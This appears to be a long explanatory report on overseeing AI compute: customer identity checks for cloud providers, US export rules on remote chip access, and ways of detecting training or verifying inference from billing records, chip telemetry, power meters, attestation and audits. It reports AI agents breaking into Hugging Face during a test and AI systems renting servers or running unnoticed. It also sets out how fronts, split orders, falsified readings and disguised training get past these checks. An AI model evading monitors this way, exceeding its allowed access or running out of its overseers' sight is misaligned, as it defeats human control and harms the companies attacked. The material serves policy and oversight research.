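Banking rules vary, but most follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. For a compute provider, a full check would have six steps:

1. Verify the customer's identity. The provider compares the customer's name, address and registration number with documents or an independent database. A working payment card proves only that someone has a card.
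2. Find the beneficial owner, meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls the customer. American banks look for anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, and for one person who runs it. Shares multiply along a chain, so someone with 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has a 30% stake.
3. Judge the risk. A university that has rented chips for years needs less scrutiny than a month-old company that wants thousands.
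4. Watch for changes, such as a new owner or a sudden jump in use.
5. Keep records, so that investigators can later work out who had which machines. FATF's minimum for banks is five years after the relationship ends.
6. Report suspicious customers to the authorities. Banks generally may not tell a customer that they have done so.

The first two steps can take a single afternoon if the customer is honest. The later steps continue for as long as the account does, and they cost more because they need staff who can tell odd behaviour from normal.

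### Egan and Heim's proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to check customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. The checks were meant to alert the government early to sudden advances in AI and to close a gap in export controls, which restricted sales of chips but not rentals.

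Their main argument is that a rental is easier to control than a sale. A compute provider can cap how much a customer rents and cut the customer off at any time, whereas a government that has allowed the export of a chip can't easily get it back or limit its use.

Under the proposal, the government would work with the industry to set a threshold of computing power and revise it as technology changes. It would tell providers which records to keep and which high-risk customers to report. It would need its own staff to run and enforce the scheme, and it would have to persuade other countries to adopt something similar, since customers could otherwise rent computing power abroad.

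The threshold is supposed to keep ordinary customers out of the scheme. As an illustration, suppose it were 10^26 FLOP in a year, borrowing the figure that the revoked executive order used for models. At 40% of their theoretical maximum, eight H100s would do this much in a year:

8 chips × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a five-hundredth of the threshold. A customer would have to rent about 4,000 H100s, costing roughly $96 million a year at October's index price, before facing an identity check. Hospitals, university labs and most start-ups would stay far below that level. The provider could apply the threshold using its billing records, without inspecting customers' code.

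This threshold would also miss almost every system that could run unnoticed. Even an AI system that needed twelve servers would use only 96 chips. Egan and Heim designed the threshold for overseeing the development of frontier models. A government that wanted to find small autonomous systems would need a much lower one, and would have to check far more innocent customers.

### Attempts to require checks in the United States

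In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for American cloud companies, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks.

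In some ways this went further than Egan and Heim's proposal. The identity checks had no minimum amount of computing power, so they would have applied to a foreigner renting one cheap web server. But the bureau mainly wanted to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind American servers, and a provider would have had no more checks to do once it had established that a customer was American.

The bureau doesn't seem to have finalised the rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. He left in place an order he had signed in 2021, which was the basis for the identity checks, so the government could still revive that part of the rule.

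California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train one of the biggest models, whatever the customer's nationality. Operators would also have had to ask about the customer's purpose and be able to promptly shut down the machines it was renting. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mostly because of disagreements about its rules for AI developers.

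American providers have no general duty to find out who their customers are. Sanctions law forbids them to deal with people and companies on government lists, so they have a reason to check customers' names against those lists, but a customer who gives a false name may pass the check.

The US government has imposed stricter checks as conditions on particular exports. Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026) describes officials setting these conditions country by country and case by case, including for deals with Middle Eastern countries. A January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how the bureau reviews exports of certain chips to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that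 the exporter must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and list intended remote users in countries that include Belarus, China and Cuba. The government may therefore receive better information about who uses some chips in China than about who uses the chips in Virginia.

### Why renting escaped export law

Export controls were designed for objects that cross borders. In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in an advisory opinion that its export regulations didn't cover providing computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,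 lists rented overseas data centres among the big loopholes in the earlier controls, along with purchases through third parties.

Congress is trying to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It still wasn't law on 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among upcoming legislation. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again.

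### The rule of November 2026

The administration didn't wait for Congress. On 19 November 2026 an interim final rule took effect, which means that it is already binding although the public can comment until 19 January. Its purpose is export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI, because a presidential order has changed the government's vocabulary.)

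Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes the rule slightly differently, as treating remote access as an export, but the rule still controls the chips, and the licence depends on who will use them.

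Those companies are ones that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. The computing power can reach them directly or indirectly, so using a reseller makes no difference in principle.

The rule also covers chips that arrived years ago. If a data centre abroad starts serving such a company on a large scale, its owner or operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved, because US export law can treat a change in who uses an item, or for what, as a transfer. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports, which is a serious threat to a company that depends on buying the next generation of American chips.

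"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

aggregate TPP = number of chips × trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. About 758 H100s, or about 300 of the newer chips in Colossus 2, reach the threshold. The clusters in the revoked executive order were about 66 times larger. The table shows what the new threshold means for customers of three sizes, again assuming that chips run at 40% of their theoretical maximum and are rented at October's index price.

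| H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | Share of the rule's threshold | Rental cost per year | Time to do 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127,000 | 1% | $192,000 | 500 years |
| 800 | 12.7 million | 106% | $19 million | 5 years |
| 8,000 | 127 million | 1,055% | $192 million | 6 months |

An operator can't stay under the threshold just by using several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility. The firm recommends that companies comment on how this total is calculated. It is unclear whether two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would count together, since the bureau's introduction refers to "an entity" and Morrison Foerster's summary to "companies".

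### What operators must know, and what the rule leaves out

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check whether people in the listed countries own or control those customers, directly or indirectly. So a certificate showing that a customer is a Singaporean company isn't enough if another company owns it.

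A provider that chooses not to ask who owns its customers, so that it won't know, takes a legal risk. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out.

A second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this part if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption doesn't appear to let an American cloud company serve large Chinese customers from Malaysia without a licence.

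Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shop or social network shows its users, don't need a licence either. This exception is odd in a rule about who the customer is, because it depends on what the customer's computers do. A provider usually can't see that, so it has to trust the customer or infer the kind of work from what it can observe from outside.

The rule refers to data centres "wherever located", but it doesn't cover those in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American company that buys chips for a site in Abilene, Texas, does none of these, so the rule doesn't affect who can rent computers there. Abroad, it doesn't apply to a customer whose owners are all in France or India, even if the nature of the customer's work is unclear.

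The licence requirement should still make ownership somewhat more visible. An overseas operator can't tell which large customers have a Chinese parent without checking, so it has a reason to ask all of them. The government will see the cases that lead to a licence application. The other answers can stay in the operator's files, where an investigator could still get them.

### A customer behind a reseller

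In an invented example, a data centre in Japan rents 8,000 H100 chips, which it installed in 2025, to a reseller in Singapore. In January 2027 the reseller rents all of them to a company registered six weeks earlier. The new company belongs to a holding company owned by a technology company in China. It says it will train a language model.

The table compares the parties' duties under the November rule with those under a fuller scheme, which would combine the six steps above with the reports to the government that Egan and Heim propose.

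| Party | Under the November rule | Under a fuller scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter | Must check the data centre's customers before sending more chips | No extra duty, since the scheme covers compute providers |
| Data centre operator | Must look past the reseller, find the Chinese parent and get a licence | Must verify the reseller, make sure it checks its own customers, and watch for sudden changes |
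| Reseller | Will have to disclose its customer if the operator is to do its job; may need a licence itself if it makes the transfer | Must verify the new company, trace its owners, ask about its purpose and keep records |
| New company | Will have to reveal its parent to get the chips | Must name the people who own and run it, and report changes |
| Government | Decides on the licence application | Receives a report if the reseller or operator considers the customer high-risk |

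If the operator checks only the reseller, it finds an established Singaporean business with a good payment record. But the reseller's customer is a six-week-old company promising to pay about $192 million a year. An operator that knew this and asked nothing more would struggle to argue later that it had no reason for suspicion.

If the ultimate owner is instead in India, the operator needs no licence, and nobody has to tell a government that an obscure new company has rented enough chips for a frontier training run. Under the fuller scheme, a company that new and large would probably still be reported.

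If the data centre were in Texas, the November rule wouldn't apply, even with the Chinese parent. But the 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to make sure its foreign reseller identified the new company. If the company rented eight chips instead of 8,000, it would be below the November threshold and any threshold designed for frontier models. Only a rule with no minimum, like the 2024 proposal, would require anyone to identify it.

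### How a dishonest customer gets through

A front is a real person or company that rents computing power on behalf of someone else. Its identity documents are genuine, so verifying them achieves little. To detect a front, the provider has to notice that the customer can't explain its own business or has no obvious source of money. An AI system using a human front would look much the same to the provider as a sanctioned company doing so.

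Companies are also easy to create. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012), in *Global Shell Games*, posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. A provider can't always look up a company's owners in a public register. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to it, which removed a source that could have helped providers check new American customers.

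The provider relies on each additional reseller to check customers honestly and competently, but a reseller has a commercial reason not to check a customer that pays well too closely. A customer can also split a large order between accounts with different providers, so that each provider sees only its own part. A regulator that received reports from all of them could add the parts together. Splitting is inconvenient for a large training run, which works best on chips with fast links between them, but it would make little difference to a group of agents that each need one server.

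Checks on who is running small AI systems may be weakest at small providers. A firm with five employees and a few hundred chips may have nobody who knows how to read a foreign company's ownership records, while a large cloud company can afford a compliance department.

Chip smuggling gives reason to expect only modest results from checks on customers. According to data from Nanos and colleagues, restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That is more power than the computers at Colossus 2 use. Exporters were already required to find out where their chips were going, but that requirement failed on a large scale. Rented chips should be easier to control because the provider keeps them, but only if the provider finds out that a customer has deceived it.

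### What banks have learned about cost and yield

The banks' experience seems discouraging at first. For *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute (2018), a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them. In one year, these banks spent $2.4 billion on compliance, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that share held across all 19 banks, roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

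The spending works out at $3,750 per report, though it also covered other duties. The best practical argument for a threshold is that a check costing this much would be a negligible expense for a customer with a $192 million contract, but would equal more than 20 years of bills for the three-person agency that used to pay Amazon at most $15 a month.

The effect on crime also seems small. *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011) put seizures at well under 1% of laundered money. But seizures don't measure how many criminals stopped using banks or how much the records helped in other cases. *Anti-Money Laundering* (US Government Accountability Office, 2020) found that most of the staff surveyed at federal law enforcement agencies used the banks' reports in investigations. It also found that the costs were proportionally higher for small banks than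 for large ones.

Compute providers should find more problems per check if they check only large customers. Banks search for bad payments among billions of ordinary ones, many of them small. Far fewer customers rent 4,000 chips, so a provider could have a person review each customer. That advantage disappears as the threshold for checking falls. If the threshold were one server, the provider would face the banks' problem with less experience and no settled idea of what suspicious computing looks like.

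### Privacy, burden and lost business

Identity checks create a file of passports and ownership records that someone could steal or misuse. A human rights group may also have good reasons not to tell a foreign government which servers it rents. These are strong arguments against the 2024 proposal's lack of a minimum, but weaker arguments against checking a company that spends $100 million a year on chips. An identity check doesn't require the provider to see the customer's data. The law could also leave most records with the provider until an investigator has a specific reason to ask for them.

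The burden of checking customers depends partly on whether a provider must check every reseller's customers itself. If each company in a chain repeats the same check, costs multiply and the companies learn little more. One party could do the check and share a signed record of it, as long as the others remained liable for relying on a check they had reason to doubt.

Companies have already lost business because of the November rule. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, and that banks have put related loans on hold. That total isn't a good estimate of what identity checks cost, because the rule was meant to stop some of that business, some may resume with licences, and the total also includes the effects of the rule's restrictions on where chips can go.

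Some companies have gone further than the rule requires. It allows small rentals and recommender systems, and lets companies apply for licences for the rest. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, describes chip sellers telling smaller cloud companies that they won't supply any company that rents capacity to Chinese firms. Banks do something similar when they drop whole categories of customers because checking each customer costs more than the accounts are worth. This can weaken oversight, because legitimate customers who lose access to careful providers may move to careless ones.

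Customers might also leave for countries with looser checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes real trade-offs between restricting remote access and supporting competitiveness and innovation. The United States has unusual leverage for now, because the best chips depend on American technology and operators abroad want to keep buying them. That leverage will shrink if Chinese chips improve. Egan and Heim included diplomacy in their plan because a check required by several countries would drive away less business than one that applies only to American providers.

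### When the customer is genuine

Know-your-customer checks would be most useful against an AI system trying to rent its own servers. They would help much less with a forgotten agent on a genuine customer's account, because the account has a verified owner and a valid card. They also wouldn't stop a rogue deployment, because the AI company's right to use the chips isn't in doubt.

Checking OpenAI's identity would not have prevented its agents from breaking into Hugging Face. It could have helped in an emergency, because a provider that noticed something strange could have called the right person at OpenAI. But that person would have needed to know more than whose account it was. OpenAI's on-call staff knew which test had set off the June alert and still let the test continue.

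## Telling what kind of work is running without reading its contents

A compute provider can learn something about its customers' jobs without reading their code or data. Chips training a model use electricity, memory and network links differently from chips running a model for users. Inferring the type of job from such patterns is called workload classification. It has been very accurate in recent experiments, though those on real hardware used at most eight chips at a time.

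### What a provider's records suggest

Heim and colleagues describe several signs that separate a large training run from inference.

| Sign | Large training run | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Tens of thousands, on fast links | Any number, often on separate servers |
| Duration | Weeks or months | As long as requests keep arriving |
| How hard the chips work | Fairly constant | Rises and falls with demand |
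| Traffic between servers | Heavy, in regular patterns | Usually lighter |
| Traffic with the outside world | Little during the run | Frequent requests and answers |

The number of chips and the duration come from billing records. Providers often already collect the rest to keep their clusters working properly. They see less when a customer rents a "bare metal" machine, which has none of the provider's software on it.

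None of these signs is decisive. A company using a model to summarise ten million documents overnight will show steady chip use and little outside traffic, although it isn't training anything. A lab testing a new training method on eight chips won't show the scale of a large run. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers ask large customers what they intend to run, compare the answers with the signs, and follow up when they don't match.

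### How much computing a customer used

Even a provider that can't tell what a job is can estimate its size:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum that the job achieves. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days. Each can do 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly an H100's peak with 16-bit numbers, and runs at 40% utilisation:

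1,000 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

That is 1% of a 10^26 threshold. Utilisation is the least certain number here, but even at 100% the total would be 2.6 × 10^24, under 3% of the threshold. The provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that this customer didn't do a reportable training run on these machines. The formula is also useful for checking published figures. Heim and colleagues say that reaching 10^26 would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but by the formula that many would do about 1.6 × 10^26, and about 38,000 would be enough.

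A treaty inspector could use the same calculation in reverse. The operator would list its jobs, and the inspector would verify them and subtract the computing they used from what the chips could have done. The remainder would show whether there was enough computing left over for a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of this as medium. One difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10^25. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for other discrepancies, such as declared jobs that run unnecessarily slowly or chips that draw more power than those jobs need.

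This kind of accounting suits large runs, but like a site's power figures, it is far too imprecise to reveal a system running on one server.

### Experiments on real and simulated chips

Training is hard to disguise because it involves more work than inference. It first runs an example through the model, as inference does. It then works backwards to calculate how each of the model's internal numbers (its weights) should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the first step, and finally updates the weights.

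Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for signs of machine-learning training in nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second and trained a classifier to label each job as training or not. The classifier also worked on chip models that were not in its training data, with an accuracy of at least 99%.

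These readings pass through software that the machine's owner controls, so the owner could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, bypassed the software by clamping a current probe around a chip's power cables. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training because the chip briefly draws less power during it.

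A monitor can learn only what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson tried this with a similar probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). The monitor caught all 188 complete bursts of training hidden among inference in a day of recordings, with a median delay of three seconds. But it depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of that recording, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector would notice. When the recording included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign that something was wrong.

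A probe on every chip would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter for the whole building could detect training instead. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at that rate. The meter must take at least two readings a second to detect this pattern.

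| Experiment | Data | Result overall or on undisguised training | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy | 95.2% on average for most unfamiliar disguises, 43–87% for those designed with inside knowledge of the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 running 17 AI models and 25 other jobs, plus 680 of disguised training | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three unfamiliar disguises, 48–88% for a fourth (98% or more with an extra rule) |
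| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 running one small AI model | At least 99.9% of training flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% caught in five minutes | At least 87% caught within a day |

These results are impressive, and disguising training slows it down or takes more computing. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In a small experiment by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguises that worked best against the building's meter needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would notice delays or extra computing on that scale.

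But nobody in these experiments monitored a real cluster of thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from one, so they had to invent their own model of how inference uses power. They also note that their method detects a regular pulse, "not training itself", so bulk testing of a finished model could trigger a detection.

More importantly for an AI system running unnoticed, all four experiments are designed to detect training. An agent working through a long task does inference, so even a perfect classifier would put it in the permitted category. The simulated data centre even had four small training runs and four small fine-tuning jobs as background, whether or not there was a large training run to detect. The distinction may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as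 they converge, and that finished models can now gain ability from extra computing during inference.

### Ten real cases among 100,000 customers

A test that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags if rule-breaking is rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, 10 of whom are breaking a rule, and its test catches 99% of the rule-breakers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test will flag about 10 rule-breakers (99% of 10) and about 1,000 innocent customers (1% of 99,990), so only about 1% of the customers it flags have broken the rule.

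The table shows how the result changes with the test's error rate and the number of customers tested. The middle row uses Rahman and Tajdari's figures, which are 98.9% of training caught and 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged. These rates are per 30-second sample, not per customer, so a provider that sampled each customer all day would need a stricter rule for raising an alarm.

| Customers tested | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
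|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000, with the 99% test | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| All 100,000, with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates | 10 | 10 | 3,060 | 0.3% |
| The 200 largest, with the 99% test | 10 | 10 | 2 | 84% |

Testing only the largest customers helps far more than a modest improvement in the test, provided the real cases are among them. That's a reasonable assumption for frontier training runs but a poor one for small agents. A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but both tests will often wrongly flag the same unusual jobs.

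Continuous monitoring has the same problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of watching one chip. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the rate would have to be thousands of times lower for people to investigate every alarm.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the provider responds to them. A provider could send 1,000 customers a short question about their work without doing much harm, but it couldn't reasonably shut them all down or report them all to a regulator. Heim and colleagues had these more severe responses in mind when they wrote that "even a 5% error rate may be prohibitively high".

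### Attestation and signed logs

A provider checking on a customer usually controls the hardware and can trust its own measurements. But when a regulator checks on a company that owns its chips, the company could send false readings. Attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what it is or what software it has loaded, is meant to reduce this risk.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for the owners, operators and tenants of its data centre chips, can check how a chip is configured. Software on the server collects measurements of the chip's current configuration, which the chip signs with a digital certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Intel (2026) describes a related service that also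 covers the H100 and can check the chips together with the protected virtual machine that uses them.

Passing the check shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but not what work the chip has been running. To find that out, an inspector would need a log of the chip's activity that the owner couldn't alter. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements: a way of reading the chip's measurements that the owner can't tamper with, a signature on each reading so that nobody can substitute old or invented ones, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version.

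Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can generally defeat protections like these, so inspectors would also have to check the chips for damage. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores what an inspector could learn without trusting the hardware, for example from how long a chip takes to solve a problem. Such measurements could supplement attestation but lack its cryptographic guarantees.

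### Shavit's scheme for checking training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the most complete scheme for verifying training when the owner may be lying. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It has four steps:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. It also stores a hash of them, a short fingerprint that would change if the weights did.
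2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. The owner must produce a transcript that explains each one.
4. The inspectors check that the transcript really would have led to those weights, and that the run it describes was allowed.

Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, so that an owner couldn't keep some of them secret.

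Inspectors can sample because a large run leaves evidence on many chips. If a fraction q of the chips hold evidence and inspectors check s of them, then:

chance of missing the run = (1 − q)^s

Shavit considers an owner with 100,000 chips and a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 3,800 H100s to finish in 30 days. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will have saved them within the month, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence of the run. Checking 64 random chips a month then leaves about a 10% chance of missing it (0.964^64 ≈ 0.1). Even with 10 million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of this size, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

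By the same formula, smaller systems take more checks to detect. If only eight of the 100,000 chips held evidence, it would take about 29,000 checks a month to have the same 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

The scheme also depends on solving some open problems. Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much computing as the original, and small hardware differences would keep the results from matching exactly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check only parts of a run. *ReplayAudit* (2026) seals the records of a fine-tuning job (a short training run that adapts an existing model) and repeats selected stretches of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) repeats sampled blocks of fine-tuning or inference inside a protected part of a processor.

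A mathematical proof that each step was correct would be better still, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes the straightforward way of producing one as impractical for large language models. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), some methods of producing such proofs work only for tiny models, and an influential earlier method, which repeats parts of a run, is impractical at scale because it requires storing so much data.

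### Repeating samples of inference

Inference is easier to check than training because each answer is a small, separate piece of work. An inspector can rerun the declared model on a few recorded questions and see whether its answers match the recorded ones.

The difficulty is that computers can produce different outputs from the same model and input, even when their operators are honest. Models choose each token (a word or part of one) partly at random, and tiny rounding differences can change the choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times with the random element switched off and still produced 80 different answers.

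The provider and the inspector can start their random number generators from the same seed. The inspector then checks, token by token, whether the declared model would have made the same choices as those in the provider's answer. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. If the provider has secretly substituted a heavily compressed version of the model, the inspector can detect it almost every time from 300 tokens. The inspector can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

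Both sides also need the same software for choosing tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of a program that doesn't use a random number when only one token is possible. If the inspector's program does use one, the two programs will use different random numbers from then on.

Companies have their own reasons to use such checks. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made its models' answers worse for weeks before anyone detected it. But the method only tests answers that the provider hands over, so it can't reveal a job that the provider leaves out.

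In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose to close that gap with devices on every cable into and out of a cluster. The devices would store hashes of all the data that passed. An auditor could later pick some hashes, demand the original data and have a secure facility check it. The owner could still run a secret job, but would have trouble getting the results out.

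### What exists in late 2026

| Method | What it can establish | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting from bills | The most computing a customer could have done | Providers have the records |
| Classifier using chip readings | Whether a chip is probably training a model | Tested on up to eight chips |
| Current probe on a chip | The same, without trusting the owner's software | Tested on one chip |
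| Power meter for a whole site | Whether a large training run is probably under way | Simulated |
| Attestation | That a chip is genuine and its configuration is intact | Available for recent chips |
| Activity logs that an owner can't falsify | What each chip was doing over time | Proposed |
| Shavit's scheme | Whether a large training run followed the rules | Proposed, with research on some parts |
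| Repeating samples of inference | That declared answers came from the declared model | Open-source code available |
| Hashes of all traffic | That an owner hasn't left out any data | Designed |

The proposed methods may take a long time to develop. Experts consulted for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gave views on building verification between rival countries into hardware that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which seems a cheap way to find out whether at least one of these ideas works.

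### Confidentiality and encrypted computing

Confidentiality matters to AI companies as well as hospitals, since a leading model's weights may be worth billions of dollars. Most of the methods above preserve it, because bills and power readings don't contain the data itself.

These readings aren't completely private, though. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and even to reconstruct users' text. A regulator that put a very fast probe on every chip could therefore collect much more than it needed. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the number of readings by a factor of 256, so a rule could require slower probes, which reveal less. A meter for the whole building would reveal even less.

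Some customers use confidential computing to hide their work from the provider. A chip runs the job in a protected area that the provider can't read, even though the provider owns the machine. The customer can use attestation to check that this protection is on before sending any data.

An AI system can't hide completely from a provider that is unable to read its customers' data, because the provider still knows how many chips the customer rents, how much power they use and how much data they send. It can also still turn them off. Providers ordinarily don't look at customers' data anyway, but they lose the ability to look in an emergency, such as when an agent on their machines is attacking another company. That loss is real, but small compared with the harm of exposing every hospital's data to every host.

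Confidential computing can also help inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a developer and an evaluator agreeing on a test program, which then runs on a private model with private questions. Each side learns only the result. The board doubts that this would be secure against every government, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that such techniques were still unproven in everyday use.

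A sensible compromise would be for providers to keep basic usage records for every customer, classify the work of only their largest customers, and look at contents only with the customer's permission or a legal order. Small systems would get the least attention, but classifying every customer's work would mostly produce false alarms.

### Identical jobs with different purposes

None of these methods can show whether an ordinary-looking inference job serves a purpose that a person chose. Shavit similarly points out that training a beneficial model and training a criminal one require the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

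A company could run two copies of the same agent on identical servers. One drafts replies to customers, and an employee checks them every morning. The other drafts replies about a product the company no longer sells, and nobody reads them. Both servers would pass attestation. A classifier would correctly label both jobs as inference, and an inspector who regenerated a sample of the answers would find that they came from the declared model. Even reading the second agent's instructions would show only what somebody once wanted it to do, not whether anyone still needs the work.

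The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also doing inference, as part of a test the company had started on purpose. During the break-in, a classifier could have confirmed that they weren't training a model, and an inspector could have confirmed which model was producing their answers. Neither finding would have revealed the break-in.

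## Auditing AI companies that run models for themselves

A compute provider can ask who its customer is and compare what the customer says it is doing with how the chips behave. This helps very little when an AI company owns the computers, because no outside host bills the company or has a reason to ask what a job is for. Its managers may give each team a budget of chip time, but outsiders don't see those budgets.

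Even though OpenAI rents computing capacity at Abilene from Oracle, an identity check there wouldn't show Oracle which OpenAI team started a job, or whether a person started it at all.

AI companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release is too late for some of the most severe risks, because a model could start a rogue deployment months earlier. Tests of the model alone also don't show whether the company's monitoring covers everything the company runs. An outsider can check that only from inside the company, so the company has to grant access or be required to by law.

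### What four laws require

Three American states and the EU have passed laws covering the developers of the most advanced models. These laws deal with internal use mainly through risk assessments that the companies carry out themselves.

| Law | Who it covers | What companies must report, to whom and when | Closest thing to an account of chip use |
|---|---|---|---|
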